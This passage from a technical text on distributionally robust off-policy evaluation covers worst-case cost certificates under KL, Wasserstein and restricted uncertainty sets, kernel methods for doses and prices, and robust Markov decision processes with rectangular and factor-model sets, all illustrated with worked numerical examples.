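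Learning a policy again requires predictions for a continuum of $\alpha$ values, because a first guess of $\alpha$ that suits one policy may be far off for another. Kallus and colleagues use a random forest, which predicts by averaging similar past records, so the same weights give a prediction of $e^{c/\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$. The learned policies were about 1% better in worst-case value at a radius of 0.1, and the advantage faded at larger radii. Running time grows with the square of the number of records instead of in proportion to it. Kallus and colleagues still consider plain weighting attractive for learning, and suggest training policies both ways and choosing between them with the localised estimator.

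### Doses and prices

If the action is a dose or a price, almost no record matches the target policy's action exactly, so nearly every weight is zero. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data* (Leung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact match with a *kernel*, a function that gives full weight to records near the target action and little to distant ones. The weight becomes $K_h(\pi(x_i)-a_i)/f_0(a_i \mid x_i)$, where $f_0$ is the density of logged actions and the *bandwidth* $h$ sets how quickly the kernel falls off with distance. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

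The kernel widens the interval because it uses only records near the target dose, so the standard error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nh}$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. It also shifts the interval by mixing in the costs of neighbouring doses, which adds a bias proportional to $h^2$. At a dose where the risk peaks, the neighbouring doses are safer, so the bias makes the policy look safer than it is.

Leung and colleagues choose the bandwidth that minimises mean squared error, and this bandwidth is proportional to $n^{-1/5}$. The bias and the standard error then shrink at the same rate, so an interval that ignores the bias stays off-centre relative to its width, however large the log is. Such an interval is acceptable for comparing policies, but not for a 95% bound on cost.

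In one simulation, the best worst-case reward in the policy class is known to be 6.41. The kernel method's estimate for the policy it learned averaged 6.24. The earlier method, with doses grouped into two, three or four bins, gave 5.88, 5.85 and 5.83. The kernel method was clearly better, but its shortfall of 0.17 is about fifty times the reported standard error. Smoothing may account for much of this shortfall, because the best policy gives everyone the lowest dose in the logged range, and a kernel at that edge can only average over higher doses, which have lower rewards.

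They also used the records of 3,306 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust to the patient. The researchers generated doses and rewards for these real patients from formulas. They trained on patients under 70 and tested on older ones, with the same reward formula for both, so only the mix of patients changed. A robust policy with a radius of 0.4 earned 6.454 on average and the non-robust one 6.377, with standard errors of about 0.045. The gap was somewhat wider at the 5th percentile of runs, where the robust policy earned 4.244 and the non-robust one 4.058. At radii of 0.6 and 0.7, the robust policy did slightly worse on average than the non-robust one.

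*Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) combines the kernel with localisation for a shop that wants to guarantee a minimum expected revenue. Revenue drops to zero once the price exceeds what the customer will pay, so the paper assumes that the distribution of customers' valuations is smooth, rather than revenue itself. The method fits the density of logged prices and two regressions at a first guess of $\alpha$. The requirement on the product of errors is slightly easier to meet than with separate actions, because the kernel estimate itself converges more slowly.

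Xu and colleagues require *undersmoothing* for a valid interval, meaning a bandwidth small enough for the bias to vanish relative to the standard error. In their simulations they used bandwidths proportional to $T^{-1/4.9}$, where $T$ is the number of records, and compared them with $T^{-1/5}$. The first choice satisfies the theorem but changes almost nothing in practice, because the ratio of bias to standard error falls only like $T^{-0.01}$. With 100,000 records, the ratio is still 89% of what it would be without undersmoothing, and halving it would take about $10^{29}$ records. An operator who needs the interval to be right should choose a much smaller bandwidth and accept a wider interval, or estimate the bias and correct for it.

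The simulations had three customer features, one of them irrelevant, and prices between 0.5 and 3. Averaged over 20 runs, the doubly robust estimator had a lower mean squared error than kernel weighting when there were enough records, but it could be less stable with fewer than 1,000 records. Kallus and colleagues found a similar pattern with discrete actions.

### A robust method for a changed policy

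*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) has "robust" in its name but addresses a different problem: estimating how people would rate a new language model's answers from human ratings of an old model's answers. The old model is the behaviour policy and the new one is the target policy. Ordinary importance weights fail because the probability of a long answer is a product of many word probabilities, so the ratio between two models is usually close to zero and occasionally enormous. These probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

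The method takes an automatic judge's average score for the new model's answers and adds a weighted average of the judge's errors on the old answers, with more weight on old answers that resemble new ones. To find the weights, it represents each prompt and its answer as a point and minimises the Wasserstein distance between the weighted old points and the new points. Since the weights are otherwise unconstrained, the exact solution matches each new point to its nearest old one. In an artificial test with 1,000 rated and 2,000 unrated cases, the method had the lowest average error of the estimators compared.

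Xiang and colleagues assume that both sets of prompts come from the same distribution and that the same rating function applies to both, so only the model changes, although they write of robustness to distribution shift. The method has no uncertainty set and no worst case, so it does ordinary off-policy evaluation with $P_1 = P_0$. If the unrated prompts came from new users, the matching might correct for the new mix of prompts, much as reweighting does under covariate shift. But the estimate would not change if people began to judge the same answers differently.

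### How far the confidence level can be trusted

The intervals for the worst-case cost are all asymptotic, so their stated confidence is correct only in the limit of large samples. The approximation is good in the small bandit. With 100 incidents among 2,000 matching records and a radius of 0.01, the worst-case bound is 9.5% using an exact binomial bound on the logged rate and 9.4% using the normal approximation.

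The procedure is unreliable when incidents are rare. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, the true rate is 0.2%, and the operator has 5,000 records, of which about 1,000 match the target policy. In 13.5% of samples, none of the matching records contains an incident. The estimated worst-case cost is then zero at every radius, because the distributions in a KL set give no probability to outcomes missing from the data. The estimated standard error is also zero. The procedure would therefore certify, with nominal 95% confidence, a policy that exceeds the limit even in the logged environment. An exact 95% bound avoids this error because zero incidents in 1,000 records is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, which is above the limit.

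Blanchet and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every possible reward has at least some minimum probability in every context. They also prove a finite-sample bound on how far a learned policy can fall short of the best robust policy. The bound depends on that minimum probability and on the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy takes any action. If these are 3% and 20%, as they might be in the small bandit, the bound for choosing between two policies at 95% confidence starts to apply at about 5 billion records, where it still allows a shortfall of 100 percentage points. The bound proves that the error shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, but it is too loose to use in a certificate.

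The confidence level also applies only within the chosen radius. The certificate from 10,000 records covers environments within 0.01 nats. The earlier shift from 10% to 40% hard cases, which gave an incident rate of 11%, is 0.31 nats away. A radius of 0.31 would include it but raise the worst-case rate to 29%, because the adversary may use the whole distance to make incidents more frequent, even if the operator knows that only the mix of cases will change.

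## Limiting the shift to named parts of the environment

A KL set wide enough to cover a large change in the mix of cases also includes environments where incidents have become far more common among cases of the same kind. If an operator has good reason to think only the mix of cases will change, they can leave those environments out.

### Why a set around the whole distribution is pessimistic

The usual KL set is centred on the joint distribution of contexts, actions and costs. When costs are 0 or 1, the worst-case distribution in this set gives every incident the same extra weight, whether the case was easy or hard, which in effect turns safe decisions into incidents. Raising the incident rate from 5% to 10% this way requires a KL divergence of only 0.021 nats.

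An adversary that can change only the mix of contexts has to bring in more hard cases, and 77% of those end safely. It must raise their share from 10% to 35%, which takes

$$0.35\log\frac{0.35}{0.10} + 0.65\log\frac{0.65}{0.90} \approx 0.227 \text{ nats}.$$

The table shows four environments in which the small bandit's overall incident rate is exactly 10%. Each is the worst case in a different kind of set.

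| What may change | Break-even radius (nats) | Hard share | Rate in easy cases | Rate in hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts and costs jointly | 0.021 | 11.9% | 6.1% | 38.7% |
| Only costs | 0.025 in each context | 10% | 7.5% | 32.7% |
| Only the mix of contexts | 0.227 | 35% | 3% | 23% |
| Both, with separate radii | 0.010 for costs, 0.032 for contexts | 18.3% | 5.7% | 29.1% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from holding the costs fixed. Holding the mix fixed helps little here because the joint adversary hardly changed it.

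With costs of 0 and 1, the joint worst case depends on the target policy only through its logged incident rate. Certifying a policy at 0.01 nats is therefore the same as lowering the limit from 10% to about 6.3%. A policy with a 5% rate in every context gets the same break-even radius as the policy in the small bandit, although no change in the mix of contexts could raise its rate. Mu, Chandak and colleagues point out in *Factored DRO* (2022) that, because all bad outcomes gain weight equally, the "robust" policy is the one ordinary training would have chosen. They observed this in their experiments.

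### Naming the covariates that may shift

Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs*, have a domain expert name the covariates $Z$ whose distribution may change, such as age. Everything else keeps its logged distribution given $Z$, including the cost given context and action. No value of $Z$ may become more than $1/\tau$ times as likely as in the logs, where the analyst chooses $\tau$ between 0 and 1. For costs, the worst case is

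$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\tau}E_0\big[(v(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}, \qquad v(Z) = E_0\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}\,c \,\Big|\, Z\right],$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. This is a CVaR of group averages. The adversary can bring in more old patients, but it can't select the particular old patients who were going to have an incident, as it could in a joint set. With $\tau = 0.5$, the small bandit's worst case is 7% if only difficulty may shift and 10% if everything may.

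The algorithm for a bandit has four steps:

1. Compute the importance weight of each record.
2. Multiply its cost by the weight.
3. Estimate the average weighted cost for each value of $Z$.
4. Minimise the expression above over $\eta$.

If $Z$ is continuous, most values occur only once, so step 3 requires assuming that the average changes smoothly with $Z$. The researchers then estimate an upper limit on the worst case, using a Lipschitz constant that the analyst has to choose.

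Singh and colleagues offer evidence that shifts are often partial. They tested three real datasets for changes in individual features, and in loan records, only 4 of 28 features differed between the periods before and after 2006. Such tests can miss small changes, though, and they don't show whether a new policy's costs would have stayed the same.

Their main bandit experiment used records of 5,528 patients on warfarin, with a reward of 1 for a correct dose. The researchers progressively removed patients whose race was recorded, which raised the share of patients with unknown race. The dosing policy was less accurate for those patients. The restricted set gave estimates closer to the true accuracy than the joint set or plain importance weighting did. The joint method's mean squared error was about 0.7, which is suspiciously large. If it used the same $\tau$ of 0.8, a joint set could lower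 the policy's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, which would give a squared error of about 0.04. The rest probably comes from how that method handled the importance weights.

On artificial data, the ordinary estimate had the lowest squared error under small shifts, the restricted set under moderate ones and the joint set under large ones. Squared error penalises a bound that is too high as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. For a certificate, it matters more how often the bound was at least as high as the true cost.

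The researchers also applied the restriction to next-state probabilities in a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states, where discharge scores +1 and death −1. The policy's estimated value was −0.037 with no shift, −0.939 when all the dynamics could change, and −0.662 when only glucose levels could behave differently. The researchers describe the last two as 21-fold and 14-fold decreases, which doesn't match the paper's table. If we ignore discounting and assume every patient is eventually discharged or dies, these values correspond to death rates of 52%, 97% and 83%. Restricting the shift gives a clearly less pessimistic estimate, but an 83% bound on the death rate would certify very little.

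*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper, reports the same off-policy results, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It adds a causal justification for the set. The expert draws a causal graph and marks the variables that the environment can change directly. Causal methods usually guard against changes of any size in those variables, whereas a KL set limits the size of the shift but lets any variable change. The paper applies both restrictions and calls the shifts that satisfy them *bounded interventions*.

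This overlap reduces to the set above only if the graph has no unrecorded common causes and nothing else in the graph influences the marked variables. Suppose, for example, that age affects both weight and risk. Reweighting the logs towards heavier patients also changes the mix of ages, whereas a change of diet could make people heavier at every age. The reweighted logs would then give the wrong risk for the new population.

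### Letting only the costs shift

*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) restricts the set in the opposite way, holding the mix of contexts fixed and letting the cost distribution in each context move by up to $\rho$ nats. The worst case covers only changes in the response to an action, because an operator can often correct for a new mix of contexts.

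The best $\alpha$ in the KL formula now differs between contexts. Written for costs, the worst case is

$$\min_{\alpha(\cdot)>0,\;\eta(\cdot)} E_0\Big[\alpha(x)\,e^{(C-\eta(x))/\alpha(x)-1} + \eta(x) + \alpha(x)\rho\Big].$$

Adding the function $\eta(x)$ removes the logarithm from the earlier formula, leaving a plain average that standard fitting methods can minimise. As with a single $\alpha$, a poor fit loosens the bound but keeps it valid, provided the estimate of the average is sound.

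The analyst then computes a doubly robust average with cross-fitting, which requires splitting the logs into at least three parts. One part is used to fit the behaviour policy and the two functions, another to learn to predict the bracketed quantity from the context, and a third to compute the average. The estimate is approximately normal in large samples even when the fitted functions converge more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

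The theory requires the probability of the highest possible cost to stay below $e^{-\rho}$ in every context. Continuous costs always satisfy this, but costs of 0 and 1 may not. At 0.01 nats, the condition fails in any context where more than 99% of decisions end in an incident, though the worst-case incident rate there is simply 100%. A more serious problem for a cost limit is that if a context has no incidents under $P_0$, its worst-case incident rate stays at zero at every radius.

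Wang and colleagues argue that joint sets waste part of the radius on shifts that can't happen. How much this matters depends on how well contexts predict costs. In the small bandit, the break-even radius rises only from 0.021 to 0.025. If incidents occurred only in hard cases, at a rate of 50%, the overall rate would still be 5%, but reaching the limit would take a shift of 0.69 nats in each context. This large value is reassuring only if easy cases can't start producing incidents.

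Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, avoid that problem by using Wasserstein distance, which allows new outcomes. They consider policies that choose whom to treat, and first let outcomes change while everyone's characteristics stay the same. If outcomes are unbounded, a radius of $\varepsilon$ makes every policy's worst-case cost exactly $\varepsilon$ higher than its logged cost. The break-even radius is therefore the limit minus the logged cost, and the policy with the lowest logged cost also has the lowest worst-case cost.

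The result is different when characteristics can shift as well. Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be a person's costs without and with treatment, and let $h_0(X)$ and $h_1(X)$ be the distances to the nearest characteristics that the policy leaves untreated or treats. The worst-case cost is

$$\min_{\eta \ge 1}\; E_0\big[\max\{C_0-\eta h_0(X),\; C_1-\eta h_1(X)\}\big] + \eta\varepsilon .$$

With a penalty of $\eta$ per unit of distance, the adversary moves people across the treatment threshold when this raises their cost by more than the penalty for the move. In one of the paper's examples, a policy has the same average welfare in two populations, but for small radii, welfare falls twice as fast in the one where people with large treatment effects are close to the threshold. An analyst can't detect this difference from the logged average. The analyst also never observes both $C_0$ and $C_1$ for the same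 person, so without further assumptions the data give only a range for the worst case.

An advantage of this set is that $\varepsilon$ is easy to interpret, as the largest change in the average treatment effect or in the average untreated outcome. In a training programme for Kenyan businesses, untreated firms' profits drifted by about 13 shillings a year, so Adjaho and Christensen suggest a radius of about 50 for a policy introduced four years after the experiment. That radius is better seen as a minimum, because the distribution of profits can change a lot while its average hardly moves.

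Restricting the shift to costs works best together with the reweighting described earlier. Suppose a large sample shows that 30% of deployment cases in the small bandit are hard. Reweighting gives a cost rate of 9%, and the operator then has to consider the worst case only for the costs. The break-even radius is about 0.0008 nats in each context, which corresponds to cost rates of 3.7% in easy cases and 24.7% in hard ones, so the policy passes with almost no margin.

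### Separate radii for contexts and costs

An operator might certify the policy once for changes in the mix and once for changes in costs, but these separate certificates don't cover both changes happening together. If 20% of cases are hard, and the rate is 30% for hard cases and 6% for the rest, each change is well within its own break-even radius, but the overall rate is 10.8%.

Mu and colleagues handle such combinations with one KL radius for the contexts and another for the rewards. They apply the KL formula twice, first to find the worst average reward for each context and action, then to find the worst mix of contexts given those averages. The break-even points then form a curve of radius pairs instead of a single radius. In the small bandit, a cost radius of 0.01 nats allows a context radius of 0.032, and a cost radius of 0.005 allows about 0.07.

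They prove that the estimate's error shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{\log(n)/n}$, but only for a finite list of contexts, each with some minimum probability. For continuous contexts, they fit a model that predicts successive powers of the reward and combine the predictions in a Taylor series. Fitting the exponential directly was unstable when $\alpha$ was small. The Taylor version lacks this guarantee, so an operator using it for a certificate would need another way to check its error.

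### Using partial knowledge of the deployment population

Sometimes the operator knows a few facts about the new population but has no sample from it. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, express such facts as limits on averages, for example a mean age between 40 and 45. They pick the distribution within these limits that is closest to the logs in KL divergence, called the *information projection*, and treat it as the deployment environment. They use a KL set around the estimated projection to account for sampling error.

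Using the projection is risky for a cost limit, because it is the smallest change that fits the known facts. Suppose the operator of the small bandit knows only that between 25% and 40% of deployment cases will be hard. The projection has a 25% share of hard cases and a cost of 8%, but a 40% share would give a cost of 11%. A certificate would have to cover the whole range.

In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a heart-disease classifier on 20 patients from the oldest fifth of the men in a dataset of 303 people. They also supplied the averages of the full dataset to within 0.001. For some radii, the classifier did about as well as a model trained on everyone. But the averages included that of the disease label. For a cost certificate, this would be like knowing the average cost in deployment, which is the number the operator is trying to bound.

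Their off-policy experiment used up to 400 inventory-control records, and only the costs were unknown. At small radii, the method was more accurate and less variable than importance weighting. Only the policy changed between logging and evaluation, so the experiment doesn't test robustness to a new environment. The finite-sample guarantee was vacuous at these sample sizes. It bounds the probability of underestimating the cost by $(N+1)^{|S|+|A|}e^{-rN}$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With $N = 400$ records and radius $r = 0.01$, the bound exceeds 1 for any number of states and actions.

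### When an exclusion is wrong

A restricted set lets the operator certify a policy against much larger changes of the kind that seem likely. But if a change the operator ruled out does occur, the certificate no longer holds, and the operator can't detect this from the data. Suppose the operator certifies the small bandit for any hard share up to 35%, with the incident rates fixed. A sample from the new site shows a share of 30%, which is within the set. But the additional hard cases strain the staff, and the incident rate among hard cases rises from 23% to 30%. The overall rate is then 11.1%, although neither the logs nor the new contexts showed a problem.

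This kind of mistake is plausible. In the welfare-to-work experiments discussed earlier, measured covariates explained less than a tenth of the estimated variation in effects between sites. Adjaho and Christensen call holding outcomes fixed given characteristics "arguably restrictive", though they accept that knowing the cause of the shift would justify a sharper set. Singh and colleagues themselves warn against relying on such results without examining the causal assumptions.

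A joint set also excludes some environments, as any set with a limited radius does. The joint set of 0.021 nats leaves out every environment in which 35% of cases are hard, even if the incident rates haven't changed, but this exclusion isn't listed among the assumptions. If the assumption is instead that the incident rate among hard cases will stay at 23%, a senior nurse can dispute it, or records from another hospital can show that it's wrong. Hardly anyone could say whether 0.021 nats is enough. Named exclusions are therefore preferable, provided that someone who knows the deployment site examines them.

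The operator can also use both kinds of set. If the upper bounds for the joint set and the context-only set each hold with 97.5% confidence and neither bound exceeds the limit, then with 95% confidence the policy meets the limit in every environment in either set.

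## Worst-case cost over many steps

In a Markov decision process, a change in the environment can affect every step, not just one. A *robust Markov decision process* allows the transition probabilities to lie anywhere in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. We assume here that the logged transition probabilities are known, since estimating the worst case from logs is a separate problem.

### The robust Bellman equation

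Let $c(s,a)$ be the immediate cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V_t(s)$ be the target policy's worst-case expected cost over the next $t$ steps, starting from $s$. Then $V_0 = 0$ and

$$V_t(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[c(s,a) + \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_{t-1}(s')\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of allowed next-state distributions. This is the *robust Bellman equation* for a fixed policy: immediate cost plus the largest expected future cost. The analyst works backwards, computing $V_1$ for every state, then $V_2$ from $V_1$, and so on. Each maximum is a one-step worst-case mean with $V_{t-1}$ in place of the cost, so the earlier formulas for total variation, KL divergence and the density ratio still apply.

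If the process has no fixed end, the analyst multiplies future costs by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ and repeats the update until the values settle. The values converge because the update is a *contraction*. Suppose two guesses at the values differ by at most $d$ in any state. Under each allowed distribution, the expected next values differ by at most $d$, so their maxima over those distributions do too, and discounting reduces the difference to at most $\gamma d$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error falls by a factor of 1,000 in about 690 rounds.

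*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats this calculation as an ordinary decision process in which the adversary makes the decisions. The states are the same, but in each state the adversary chooses the transition probabilities. A single environment is therefore worst from every starting state, so changing the mix of starting states affects the total cost but not which environment is worst.

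### A hundred steps with a small risk at each

Suppose an episode lasts up to 100 steps, and each step has a probability of 0.0005 of an incident, which costs 1 and ends the episode. The limit is still 10%. With $q$ as the incident probability at one step, the equation becomes

$$V_t = \max_q\,\big[q + (1-q)\,V_{t-1}\big].$$

Since $V_{t-1}$ is never above 1, the largest allowed $q$ is always the worst. Call it $\bar q$. Then $1 - V_t = (1-\bar q)(1-V_{t-1})$, and over the whole episode

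$$V_{100} = 1 - (1-\bar q)^{100}.$$

| Set at each step | Largest incident probability per step | Worst-case incident probability per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Logged environment only | 0.0005 | 4.9% |
| Density ratio, $\Lambda = 2$ | 0.0010 | 9.5% |
| Total variation, radius 0.001 | 0.0015 | 13.9% |

The policy passes with the density-ratio set and fails with the total variation set. It reaches the limit when the incident probability is about 0.00105 per step, which corresponds to a break-even $\Lambda$ of 2.1 or a total variation radius of 0.00055. In the small bandit, the break-even values were 2 and 0.05. The total variation radius is about a hundred times smaller here because the adversary can add incident probability equal to the radius at every step.

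With more than one state, the adversary can also raise the cost by steering the system into bad states. Suppose incidents happen only after a part has worn out. The part wears out with probability 0.001 per step, a worn part causes an incident with probability 0.015 per step, and nobody replaces it during the episode. If the part starts unworn, the logged probability of an incident over 100 steps is 4.6%.

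Now let $\Lambda = 2$. With one step left, the worst-case incident probability is 3% for a worn part and zero for a sound one. With two steps left, it is 5.9% for a worn part and 0.006% for a sound one, because the sound part may wear out in time to cause an incident at the last step. With 100 steps left, it is 12.6% for a sound part. The policy therefore fails at $\Lambda = 2$ because the adversary doubles both the rate of wear and the rate of incidents. It fails even though its logged cost is slightly lower than in the one-state example.

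### Why the set has to be rectangular

The recursion takes a separate maximum for each state and action. The result is the worst-case cost over $\mathcal{P}$ only if these choices always combine into an environment in $\mathcal{P}$. An *(s,a)-rectangular* set allows any combination of choices across state-action pairs. An *s-rectangular* set allows any combination across states but may link the actions within a state. If it does, the recursion takes the maximum outside the sum over actions.

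Otherwise, the recursion can overstate the worst case. Suppose an alarm sounds with the same unknown probability $p$ each time staff check it. If it sounds at the first check, they begin an emergency shutdown. They check it again during the shutdown, and if it is silent, an incident follows. The probability of an incident is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. But the recursion sets $p$ separately at each check, using $p = 1$ at the first so that the shutdown begins and $p = 0$ at the second so that the alarm is silent. It therefore returns 100%, even though $p$ must be the same at both checks.

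This error is safe for a cost limit because the recursion gives the exact worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{P}$, called its *rectangular hull*. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) likewise note in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that the usual recursion gives only an upper bound when the set isn't rectangular. With a fixed number of steps, the recursion also lets a state's transition probabilities change from step to step. If the operator believes they will stay constant throughout the episode, this can make the bound more conservative still.

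### When rectangularity exaggerates the danger

A rectangular set allows every state to take its worst case at the same time. In the example with the worn part, suppose wear and incidents have unrelated causes, and the operator is confident that at most one of the two probabilities will double. The result is then 8.9% if wear doubles and 6.6% if incidents double, so the policy is within the limit in either case. A rectangular set that allows each change must also allow both together, which gives 12.6%. But if cold weather speeds up wear and also makes worn parts more dangerous, 12.6% is realistic.

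The rectangular bound is much too high when a shared cause makes some states worse and others better. Suppose a trip has 100 steps, each with an incident probability of 0.0005, and traffic may move between the two halves of the trip, so that the probability per step can double in one half only if it falls to zero in the other. The incident probability for the trip stays at 4.9%, but the rectangular set lets the probability per step double in both halves and gives 9.5%. The bound can be exact when a shared cause makes every state worse. If one fault raises the probability from 0.0005 to 0.0015 at all 100 steps, the true worst case is 13.9%, the same as for the rectangular set.

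The same thing happens when the set allows for sampling error. Li and colleagues point out that the smallest confidence sets for estimated transition probabilities are, in large samples, non-rectangular ellipsoids. Suppose an analyst estimates one probability in each of 100 states, with independent errors and equal standard errors. A rectangular set that contains all 100 true values with 95% confidence must allow an error of about 3.5 standard errors in every state, or 347 in total. A 95% ellipsoid allows a total of about 112, because it excludes the case in which every estimate is far too low. The errors actually sum to more than 20 standard errors from zero in only about 5% of samples.

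### Evaluation without rectangularity

An operator might therefore prefer to compute the worst case over the original set, without enlarging it. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that this is NP-hard in general, even for a fixed policy and a convex set defined by linear constraints. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem to high accuracy in polynomial time.

Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Goh and co-authors, that uses the problem of finding a round trip through $n$ cities along one-way roads, visiting each city exactly once. No fast method is known for this problem. In terms of costs, the proof works as follows:

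1. Make each city a state, and let the adversary choose the probability of taking each road.
2. Require the probabilities into each city, as well as those out of it, to sum to 1. This constraint links the states, so the set isn't rectangular.
3. Start at home and charge a cost of 1 for every step spent in another city, with discount factor $\gamma$. The adversary now wants to return home as rarely as possible.
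4. The constraint on incoming probabilities limits the average time between returns to at most $n$ steps. Because of discounting, irregular returns are worse for the adversary than regular ones with the same average.
5. The worst-case cost therefore reaches $\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}$ only if the adversary can return exactly every $n$ steps, which requires a round trip through all the cities.

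Anyone who could quickly compute the worst-case cost could therefore tell whether such a trip exists. This example involves no choice of actions, so all the difficulty comes from finding the worst environment.

A particular small problem may be solvable even though the general problem is hard. Li and colleagues give a randomised algorithm that finds the true worst case but is inefficient, and a faster one whose error grows with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular. A search that stops before it finds the worst environment underestimates the worst-case cost, so an operator may certify a policy that should fail. To avoid this, the operator needs a proven limit on the search's error to add to the result. The rectangular hull gives an upper bound without this correction.

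Switching to another kind of set doesn't solve the problem in general. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove, in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, that only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets allow a recursion, except in some cases where the immediate cost doesn't depend on the next state. Factor models are the best known of these exceptions.

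### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, study a model in which transitions from different states depend on a few shared factors. For example, a patient's genetics may influence the course of an illness at every stage. Each next-state distribution is a mixture

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s'),$$

where the weights $u_i(s,a)$ are fixed, and the adversary chooses each factor $w_i$, itself a distribution over next states, from its own set $\mathcal{W}_i$. Changing one factor changes the transitions from every state that gives it weight, so the set isn't generally rectangular.

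The recursion still works. The largest expected future cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\,\max_{w_i \in \mathcal{W}_i} \sum_{s'} w_i(s')\,V(s'),$$

and the maximum for each factor doesn't depend on the current state or action. All states therefore agree on which factors are worst, and the adversary would gain nothing by choosing different ones for different states. If the immediate cost depended on the next state as well, the states could disagree.

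But this also means that linking the states through a factor model doesn't lower the worst-case cost. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a factor model gives the same worst-case cost as its rectangular hull. They conclude that the model may describe uncertainty more realistically but doesn't provide a "genuinely distinct assessment of policy performance".

This seems to conflict with the numerical results of Goyal and Grand-Clement, who found milder worst cases with factor sets than with s-rectangular ones. They used two test problems, one with a machine that deteriorates and can be repaired, and one with a doctor who chooses among three drug doses for a patient. In each, they evaluated the policy that is best in the original environment, where its reward is scaled to 100. The table gives this policy's worst-case reward, so higher is better.

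| Problem | Largest change in any one probability | Factor set | s-rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.05 | 94.4 | 91.7 |
| Machine | 0.09 | 90.0 | 85.5 |
| Patient | 0.05 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| Patient | 0.09 | 35.6 | 31.5 |

The two sets differ in size as well as shape. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a largest single change of $\tau$, the factor set allows the next-state probabilities for one action to change by at most $\sqrt{S}\,\tau$ in total. The s-rectangular set allows a total change of $\sqrt{SA}\,\tau$ across all actions in a state. The policy always takes the same action in a given state, so the adversary can apply the whole change to that action. In the machine problem, which has two actions, the s-rectangular limit is 1.41 times as large as the factor set's, and the loss of reward is about 1.47 times as large. Much of the factor set's apparent advantage there probably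 comes from its smaller limit.

In the patient problem, the allowance is 1.73 times as large, but the losses are only 6% to 9% larger. The policy's sensitivity under either set is more striking, since changes of at most 0.05 in any one probability can halve its reward.

### Restricting how the transitions may change

An operator can also tighten the bound by excluding transitions that are impossible in deployment. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the next-state distribution is a weighted average of known *modes* and that only the weights may change. Each state-action pair has its own weights, so their uncertainty set is still (s,a)-rectangular and the recursion gives the exact worst case over that set.

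In the 100-step example, suppose the road is wet at 10% of steps, and the per-step incident probability is 0.0032 on a wet road and 0.0002 on a dry one. The average is then 0.0005, which matches the logged data. If up to 20% of steps may be wet, the average rises to at most 0.0008, and the worst-case probability of an incident during an episode is 7.7%. The policy reaches the 10% limit when about 28% of steps are wet. If every step is wet, the probability for an episode is 27%, which is the highest the bound can go however far the weights move.

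With only two outcomes at each step, a total variation set of radius 0.0003 gives the same 7.7%. The benefit of using modes here, as with naming covariates, is that someone who knows the route can judge the 20% figure. With more possible next states, modes can also improve the bound. Liu and Xu give an example with three next states and two modes, in which the allowed distributions form a short line segment. The smallest total variation set that covers this segment also includes distributions that no mixture of the modes can produce.

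The restriction fails if the modes are wrong. An incident could be more likely on ice than on a wet road, and the set would then exclude the deployment environment at every radius. The weights also vary independently between states, so the adversary can make every stretch of road in an episode as wet as the set allows, even if rain never falls on all of them at once.

Sometimes the operator also has a little data from the deployment environment. *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information (2026)* studies learning from a small number of transitions from that environment and side information about how the two environments' transition probabilities are related. With such data, the operator can centre the set on an estimate of the deployment environment instead of the logged one, which leaves less change for the radius to cover.

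Neither source of information may be enough alone. If 1,000 steps from the deployment environment contain no incident, the 95% upper limit on the incident probability is about 0.003 per step, or 26% per episode. But the operator may also know that incidents depend only on whether the road is wet, with the same two rates as before. If 200 of the 1,000 steps were wet, the 95% upper limit on the share of wet steps is about 22%, which gives an incident probability of at most 8.3% per episode, and the policy passes. This calculation treats the steps as independent. Rain tends to last, so 1,000 consecutive steps may cover only a few spells of weather and give a much less precise estimate of how often the road will be wet.

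## Robust fitted Q evaluation from logged transitions

The robust Bellman equation requires the logged transition probabilities, but an operator has only records of the form $(s,a,c,s')$, which list the state, action, cost and next state. When there are only a few states, the analyst can estimate these probabilities well by counting how often each next state follows each state and action. But a patient described by forty measurements may never be in exactly the same state twice, so the analyst needs regression to generalize from one state to similar ones.

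### Ordinary fitted Q evaluation

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards. *Fitted Q evaluation* learns this function by repeated regression:

1. Start with $\hat Q = 0$.
2. For each record, compute $y = c + \gamma\, v(s')$, where $v(s') = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')$.
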